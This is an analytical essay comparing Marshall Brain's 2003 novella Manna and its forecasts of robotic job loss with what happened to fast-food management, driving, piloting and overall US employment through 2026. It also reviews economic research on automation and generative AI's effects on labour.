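The United States has no general federal rule against dismissal by software. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A Burger-G in most American states could therefore still run version 3.0 legally, as long as it didn't discriminate or break a contract.

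### What happened to managers and pay

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey, the United States had roughly 700,000 first-line supervisors of food preparation and serving workers in 2003 and about 1.2 million by the mid-2020s. Their number grew by about 70%, while the whole food-service workforce grew by a little over a third, so the ratio rose from one supervisor for about every 14 food-service jobs to one for about every 11. Some of the increase may reflect a change of titles, since a "shift leader" may spend most of the day cooking. But a change of titles could not hide the loss of almost all these jobs, which Brain expected within a few years of 2012.

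Burger King was still adding such jobs in 2026. QSR Web's *Burger King introduces new manager role, Whopper guarantee policy* (2026) reported that the chain's American restaurants would get a new manager role, the "Your Way Champion". MediaPost's *Burger King Launches Whopper Guarantee, Guest-Focused 'Champion' Role* (2026) calls the Champion a store employee who welcomes customers, checks orders and corrects mistakes. Manna did most of that in the novella, but Burger King is giving the work to a person in the same year that it is rolling out Patty. McDonald's is automating part of it. Its ArchIQ system, due in American restaurants from 2027, will take drive-through orders and weigh each bag before it leaves the window, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

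Managers may have lost authority without losing their jobs, a change that employment figures would not show. Georgetown Law's *Whole Worker Surveillance* describes how decisions that had belonged to individual Whole Foods stores and their managers began to go through Amazon after it bought the chain in 2017.

Brain forecast that every worker under Manna would earn the legal minimum, because the only alternative was unemployment. The clearest evidence against this comes from the years after 2020. *The Unexpected Compression* (David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, 2023) found that pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers, undoing roughly a third of the growth since 1980 in the gap between high earners (the 90th percentile) and low earners (the 10th). In states where employers were shorter of workers, low-paid people were more likely to leave for better-paying jobs, and low pay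 rose faster. This is Brain's mechanism working in the opposite direction, since an employer cannot hold workers at the minimum when they have somewhere else to go, whatever software it uses.

That advantage had faded by 2025, when pay was growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker. Most of the earlier gains remained, however, and typical fast-food pay was about twice the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour. That comparison overstates employers' generosity, because Congress has not raised the minimum since 2009 and many states require much more. Brain's pay forecast also assumed mass unemployment, which hadn't arrived, so the comparison doesn't really test his theory of software managers separately.

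### Cars and lorries

Brain was much closer on vehicles. Brain gives the dates in the older text of *Manna*:

| Date in *Manna* | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 2017 | A research car drives itself door to door through rush-hour traffic | A Google car carried a passenger through Austin with no driver in 2015, though not in rush hour |
| 2018 | A robotic car and a walking robot deliver a pizza | Small wheeled robots were delivering food on American campuses by 2019, but could not climb stairs |
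| About 2024 | Makers show prototype robotic taxis and lorries | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020; Aurora began driverless freight in 2025 |
| By 2030 | Robotic cars and lorries take to the highways and accident rates start to fall | Not yet due |

Progress started earlier than he expected. In October 2005, two years after he wrote, several autonomous cars completed a 132-mile desert course, and in 2007 several drove for half a day in urban traffic conditions, according to Scientific American. These were contests on closed courses, whereas the 2015 ride, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) treats as a world first, took place on public roads.

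Turning demonstrations into a business took longer. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs most of the robotaxis (taxis with no human driver in the car) in the United States. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counted five major cities with a Waymo service in 2025 and two with a smaller service from Amazon's Zoox. By March 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars giving around 500,000 paid rides a week in ten metropolitan areas, and was aiming for a million a week by the end of the year. Tesla's driverless service was much smaller. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding it the following year.

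Waymo's half a million rides a week would take about 6,250 full-time drivers, assuming each gives two rides an hour for 40 hours a week. By comparison, the United States has a few hundred thousand taxi, shuttle and chauffeur jobs, and well over a million people drive for Uber and Lyft, many of them part-time. At this scale, a national fall in driving jobs would be hard to attribute to robotaxis.

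Local effects could be larger. The research firm YipitData estimated that Waymo took 27% of ride-hail bookings within its San Francisco service area in April 2025, more than Lyft. That share doesn't measure how much work drivers lost, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. Measuring the effect on drivers would require comparing their hours and earnings in cities with and without robotaxis, and allowing for the number of drivers competing for each fare.

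Robotaxis also need people. Every American service has had remote operators who monitor the cars and step in when needed, as Wladawsky-Berger points out. Waymo's remote staff advise the car rather than steer it. In February 2026 the company told senators that about 70 were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars, and that around half worked in the Philippines. Other workers clean, charge and repair the cars. In Atlanta, Waymo paid delivery couriers to close doors that passengers had left open. Brain's claim that robots would do all the work of looking after robots has been wrong so far, though robotaxis need far fewer of these workers than they would need drivers. His other claim, that such work would go abroad, was partly right. Some fast-food ordering work went abroad too. According to *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026),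 contractors in the Philippines were behind supposedly automated drive-through systems at Checkers and Carl's Jr. in 2023.

Driverless lorries are further behind. Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in May 2025, but within weeks the lorry's manufacturer asked it to put an observer back in the driver's seat. Aurora planned to have more than 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026. Kodiak, a competitor, has run a handful on private roads in the Texan oilfields. The United States had about 1.5 million drivers of heavy lorries in 2003 and about 2.1 million in 2024. Even if each of Aurora's 200 lorries did the work of three drivers by running without stopping for a driver to sleep, they would replace only 600 drivers, or about one in 3,500. The poor market for lorry drivers after 2022 must have had other causes, mainly weak demand for freight.

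### Pilots

Brain thought pilots would be the first to lose their jobs, because their work was already largely automated and they were very expensive. He imagined one airline removing its pilots in 2015 and undercutting the rest, which would have to follow within a few years. In his scenario, the 66,000 members of the Air Line Pilots Association would then be looking for work at Wal-Mart or McDonald's.

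No airline has done this. American airlines employed roughly 80,000 pilots in 2015 and well over 90,000 by 2023, and their median pay in 2024 was $226,600. Removing a pilot who earns that salary and flies 800 hours a year would save only about $283 an hour, or under $2 per passenger per hour on a flight with 150 passengers, not counting benefits and training.

Brain was right that computers do most of the flying. Barker's *Pilotless Planes* repeats a claim that the crew of a Boeing 777 spends seven minutes of a flight in manual control. But the crew is also there in case something fails. In 2009 birds disabled both engines of an airliner over New York, and its captain judged within minutes that it could not reach an airport and landed it on the Hudson River. In 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart, and the five pilots in the cockpit spent most of an hour working through the warnings.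 People also cause accidents, and a machine might prevent more accidents than it caused. Regulators want evidence of that before they allow flights without a crew, and it is very hard to produce.

The usual certification target for an airliner is less than one catastrophic system failure per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 274 years to fly that long. Manufacturers therefore have to demonstrate safety mostly by analysing the design, which is difficult for software that must handle situations nobody listed in advance. They would also bear more of the legal blame if there were no pilot to share it. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after software responded to a faulty sensor, made both problems worse.

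Brain also underestimated the technical work. In *Manna*, an airliner doesn't need vision because it has radar. But an older magazine article that Novell reposted says that being unable to identify nearby aircraft visually is an obstacle to fully automating airliners, and that a shortage of radio bandwidth is an obstacle to flying them from the ground.

In the novella, two pilots who are secretly terrorists crash their planes on purpose, which ends human piloting. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain and killed 150 people. Some commentators concluded, as Brain had, that humans should stop flying planes, but European regulators responded by recommending that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, advice they relaxed the following year.

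Some small aircraft can now land without a pilot's help. Garmin's emergency system, certified in 2020, first did so in a real emergency in December 2025, near Denver. But American rules still require at least two pilots on every airliner. Airbus and others had hoped to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, but in 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping two on duty.

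## Employment since 2003, and why mass unemployment had not come

American employers had about 29 million more people on their payrolls in November 2026 than in 2003. Brain had forecast "growing unemployment that we cannot stop" from about 2013. The table shows yearly averages, except in the last column. The unemployment rates up to 2020 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024). The latest payroll figure is the October total in the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables Employment and Nonfarm Aggregate Hours*, minus later revisions and November's small loss.

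| | 2003 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 | Nov 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll jobs, millions | 130.3 | 130.4 | 141.8 | 150.9 | 142.2 | 159.2 |
| Unemployment rate | 6.0% | 9.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Prime-age employment rate | 79% | 75% | 77% | 80% | 76% | 81% |

The forecast was wrong almost from its first year. U.S. unemployment was 7.4% in 2013 and fell every year until 2019, when it reached its lowest level since 1969.

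The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so in 2015 Brain could fairly have said that it missed part of the damage. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one fell from 83.0% in 2003 to 80.9% in 2015, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, but it had recovered to 83.6% by 2024. The share of that age group with a job is also higher now than when Brain wrote. Among all adults, that share has fallen by about three percentage points since 2003, mostly because more of them are retired.

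### The two peaks, and the slow hiring of 2026

Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, after house prices collapsed and brought down much of the banking system. Builders and lenders laid people off because they had too few customers. But payrolls did not regain their earlier peak until 2014, and automation may have contributed to the delay. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012), found that the United States had lost routine jobs mostly during recessions and had not regained them afterwards.

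The pandemic caused the 2020 peak in unemployment. Employment fell by 21.0 million between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and unemployment rose from 3.6% to 13.0%, the highest quarterly figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics had recorded in its household survey. Payrolls fell to a low of 130.4 million in April 2020, about their 2003 level, and recovered fully within about two years.

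Hiring in 2026 was weak, and employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. Unemployment still fell, and economists disagreed about why. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, which would mean that people were giving up looking for work. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thinks the decline is mostly an artefact of the Bureau adopting new population estimates in January 2026 without revising earlier months. The Bureau's experimental series, which does revise them, shows the labour force growing by 337,000. Berger argues that with so few new workers arriving, even very low job growth is enough to bring unemployment down. Berger's explanation seems better, although hourly pay rose by only 3.0% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, which is odd if employers are competing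 for staff.

### A test from 1965

Some of Brain's readers in 2003 thought there was already evidence for his forecasts. James Hughes, who taught health policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, recalled that 34 left-wing intellectuals had written to President Johnson in 1964 to warn that automation would soon cause widespread unemployment. The sociologist Daniel Bell had replied that this would require productivity and unemployment to rise together across the whole economy. *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future* (Hughes, 2003) argued that the recovery from the 2001 recession now met that condition.

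It did for about two years. Then unemployment fell from 6.0% in 2003 to 4.6% in 2006, as Brain had conceded it might. Bell's test is still good, because a recession can raise unemployment and a boom can raise productivity, but replacing workers on a large scale should raise both.

Economists later moved some way towards Brain's view. In 2014, Salon's *A surprising new warning on robots and jobs* quoted The Economist as saying that Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist, had seen many colleagues start to take the risk to jobs far more seriously. Unemployment continued to fall for another five years.

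### Jobs as bundles of tasks

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that most jobs combine several tasks, and that a machine which takes over one of them makes the others more valuable. Suppose a job has two steps, the product is worthless if either goes wrong, and a worker gets each step right 90% of the time. Improving to 95% on one step would add 4.5 good products per hundred. If a machine takes over the other step and gets it right 99% of the time, the same improvement adds almost 5, so the worker's skill is worth slightly more.

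Autor used the example of an excavator, which is close to Brain's backhoe. It makes a construction worker who can drive it more productive, but lowers the pay of one who can only use a shovel. Workers also gain little if many other people can easily learn the tasks that machines leave to people.

Brain did not answer this argument directly, but he described the opposite process. In *Robots in 2015*, he wrote that companies such as McDonald's and Wal-Mart broke jobs into pieces that "any warm body" could do, which kept pay low and made the workers easy to replace. Both processes occur, so a job can survive automation for the reason Autor gives and still pay poorly.

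### Lower costs and the bank tellers

Automation can also make a product so much cheaper that people buy a lot more of it. If a machine halves the labour needed per unit, a company must sell twice as much to keep the same number of workers. If prices fall in proportion to the labour per unit, employment rises when the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price) is above one. Halving the labour per unit would then raise employment by 41% if the elasticity were 1.5, and reduce it by 29% if the elasticity were 0.5.

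The best-known example is the cash machine, which Brain counted among the early signs of the robotic takeover. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, reported in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The tellers who remained spent more of their time selling accounts and loans.

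These numbers are less rosy than the way people usually tell the story:

13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93

Urban branches ended up with about 7% fewer tellers in total. Banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the number of tellers the same. Nationally, the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, by Autor's figures. Cash machines were probably not the only reason for the new branches, since in 1994 Congress also removed restrictions on banks opening branches in other states.

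The number of tellers in the United States then fell from roughly 600,000 before the financial crisis to about 350,000 by the mid-2020s. Cash machines had taken over part of a teller's work, but banking by phone removed most people's reason for going to the bank. Banks closed about a fifth of their branches.

Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) found that employment in textiles, steel and cars rose for decades as machines improved, then fell once people had about as much of the product as they wanted. Paper use also rose before it fell. Techdirt's *Are We All Destined To Lose Our Jobs To Machines?* criticized Brain's forecast by comparing it with the "paperless office", which had so far led people to use more paper than ever. American consumption of printing and writing paper has since fallen by more than half.

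Brain replied to the point about prices in the *FAQ*, writing that cheaper bread does not help somebody with no income and that shareholders would keep much of the savings anyway. This argument works only if mass unemployment has already arrived, because while most people still have wages, they can spend the money they save from lower prices on other things.

### Work that did not exist before

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divide the effects of technology into a displacement effect, the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks, and a reinstatement effect, the rise in demand when new tasks appear for people. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) they estimated both for the United States:

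| Effect on demand for labour, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the first forty years the two almost cancelled out. Over the next thirty there was a gap of 0.35% a year, adding up to roughly 10%. This is a fall in labour demand relative to output. It does not mean a tenth of all jobs disappeared, because the economy was also growing. Still, new work was no longer keeping up with automation, which is the first half of what Brain predicted.

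Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues (2024) measured new work more directly in *New Frontiers* by noting when each job title first appeared in the lists that census clerks have used since 1940. About 60% of workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. Since 1980, much of this new work has been either well-paid professional work or low-paid services, with less in the middle.

Brain objected that if the economy could create millions of good new jobs, shop and fast-food workers would already be moving into them. That is a fair complaint about pay, but people in bad jobs are still employed. He also ruled out self-employment, quoting a claim from a bestseller that nine in ten businesses fail within five years and nine in ten of the survivors fail later. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics records, about half of new businesses last five years.

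### Slow adoption and weak productivity growth

Businesses also adopt machines much more slowly than Brain expected. In a Census Bureau survey covering 2016 to 2018, only about 2% of American firms used robots, though these were mostly large firms. Cost is one reason. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Maja Svanberg, Wensu Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the price of computer vision systems with the wages they would save on tasks they could already do. At current prices, replacing workers would have saved money for only 23% of the wages paid for those tasks. Most workplaces are too small to spread the cost of a custom system, and visual tasks often take up only a small part of a worker's day. Brain thought machine vision would be the last barrier to automation, but cost was still a barrier for most of these tasks.

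Productivity figures provide an independent check on his timetable. If robots took 50 million of his 114 million jobs and output stayed the same, the remaining 64 million workers would each produce 1.78 times as much. That would add 2.9 percentage points a year to normal productivity growth if it took twenty years, or 5.9 if it took ten. Output per hour in American business actually grew by a little over 1% a year in the 2010s, well below the rate of the previous decade. If machines had been replacing workers en masse, productivity would have grown noticeably faster, even allowing for measurement error.

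Tor Dahl, a productivity expert whom Salon interviewed in 2003, overestimated the coming change as Brain did, but was optimistic about it. He said a revolution could double wealth every 12 years instead of every 36. If he meant output, that is growth of about 6% a year. American output has grown by about two-thirds in total since 2003.

After 2022, productivity growth rose above 2%, while unemployment rose from 3.6% in 2023 to 4.5% in November 2025. For a while the figures resembled Bell's pattern, but unemployment then fell to 4.0%.

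### The evidence on Brain's side

The strongest evidence that robots destroy jobs comes from American factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which had more of the industries that were adopting robots, such as carmaking. It used the pace at which the same industries had adopted robots in Europe to separate the effect of robots from other local setbacks. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

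Since about 600 in every thousand people had a job, that comes to 0.6 robots and two lost jobs per thousand people, or 3.3 jobs per robot. Brain had guessed three jobs per humanoid robot. But the total was only about 400,000 jobs lost in seventeen years. Results from other countries are milder. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that German areas with more robots lost factory jobs but gained about as many in services.

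Manufacturing as a whole lost far more jobs. According to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), it fell from 17.3 million workers in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010, and had recovered to only 12.7 million by November 2026. Robots explain only part of this loss. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) attributed at least two million lost jobs to Chinese imports, some of them outside manufacturing. Construction, where Brain also expected robots to take nearly every job, has grown from 6 million workers in his figures to 8.4 million, partly because of the boom in building AI data centres.

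Brain's worry about inequality has held up much better than his forecast of unemployment. He wrote in the *FAQ* that most of the gains from productivity were going to the wealthy and that robots would make this worse. Workers' share of the income of American businesses fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Economists disagree about how much of this fall is due to automation rather than imports, weaker unions or the growth of a few very profitable companies.

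### If machines could do the new jobs too

Brain's best argument was that robots with human abilities would take the new jobs as well, because people would no longer be "the only intelligent species around".

Three of the economists' four explanations fail if Brain is right about what machines will be able to do. Automating part of a job makes the rest more valuable only if a person still has to do the rest. Higher demand for a product creates jobs only if making it takes people. New tasks employ people only if machines can't do those too. The fourth explanation, slow adoption, doesn't depend on limits to what machines can do, but it only delays mass unemployment.

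The standard reply is that even if machines were better at everything, there would not be enough of them to do everything, so people would still find work where their disadvantage was smallest. This is correct, but it doesn't establish what that work would pay. If Brain's $10,000 robot lasted five years and worked 18 hours a day, it would work 32,850 hours at a cost of about 30 cents an hour before power and repairs. No employer would pay a person much more than that for the same work, and the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion about software, that wages end up tied to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

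The main exception is work that customers want a human to do. Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, told Salon that the essence of many jobs was "providing personal attention", and he expected growth in child care and massage. Health care and social assistance now employ 24.0 million Americans and added 470,500 jobs in the year to November 2026. Brain thought customers would happily switch to robots for this work too. Nobody has been able to test that prediction properly, because no robot can yet do most of the work.

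So the employment record since 2003 refutes Brain's dates but not his conditional claim. The machines he described did not exist during those years.

### Generative AI and the jobs it reached first

Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, comes closer than any earlier technology to competing with people across office work. The best evidence that it has already reduced employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. They made the comparison within firms, so that a company cutting back everywhere would not distort the result. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen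 by 13% relative to the least exposed. An update in November 2025 put the relative decline at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen.

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found something similar in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using the career histories of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. Firms that advertised for staff to bring in generative AI had nearly 8% fewer junior employees after six quarters than firms that did not, mainly because they hired fewer. But firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, and technology companies had hired far too many people in 2021 and 2022.

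Studies of the whole workforce find much less:

- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official pay records. AI saved its users about 3% of their time, and the effect on average earnings or hours was no more than a percent or two.
- Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet.
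- Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, found no rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Young people were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was only barely statistically significant.

These findings are compatible. If a fifth of the roughly 12 million employed Americans aged 22 to 25 work in the most exposed occupations, a 16% shortfall would be a little under 400,000 jobs, or about a quarter of a percent of all payroll jobs. That is a serious problem for new graduates but barely changes the national figures. All of these studies cover AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so the small effects they found are a poor guide to the next few years.

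Official figures up to November 2026 show losses in a few office industries rather than a general decline. The information industry, which includes software publishing, film and telecoms, lost 109,000 jobs in a year, almost 4% of its total. Finance lost 103,000, though high interest rates have hurt mortgage lenders since 2022. Professional and business services, which cover most lawyers, accountants and technology consultants, gained 197,000, leaving total employment across the three almost flat. The unemployment rate for graduates over 25 was 2.7% in August 2026, the same as a year earlier, while the rate for people who had not finished high school fell from 6.7% to 4.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate for the less educated group varies a lot from month to month, but its fall is hard to reconcile with machines replacing the least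 educated workers first.

Brain expected pilots to lose their jobs first, shop workers soon after, and cooks and cleaners later. He gave office work little attention in his calculation. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues rated how much language models could speed up the tasks in each American occupation. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed to the models, and the occupations with no exposed tasks included dishwashers and short-order cooks.

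Reich did not see this coming either. He told Salon that demand was increasing for people who could "manipulate and analyze symbols", in fields such as legal services, marketing and design, but language models turned out to be good at much of that work. Brain's own *FAQ* contained a clue. It used chess as proof that enough computing power would soon let robots fill ordinary jobs, but when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, no robot could reliably set up the board. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that adult reasoning was easier for computers than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Even so, when Salon asked him in 2003 what work would be left for people, he suggested writing magazine articles and books about robots.
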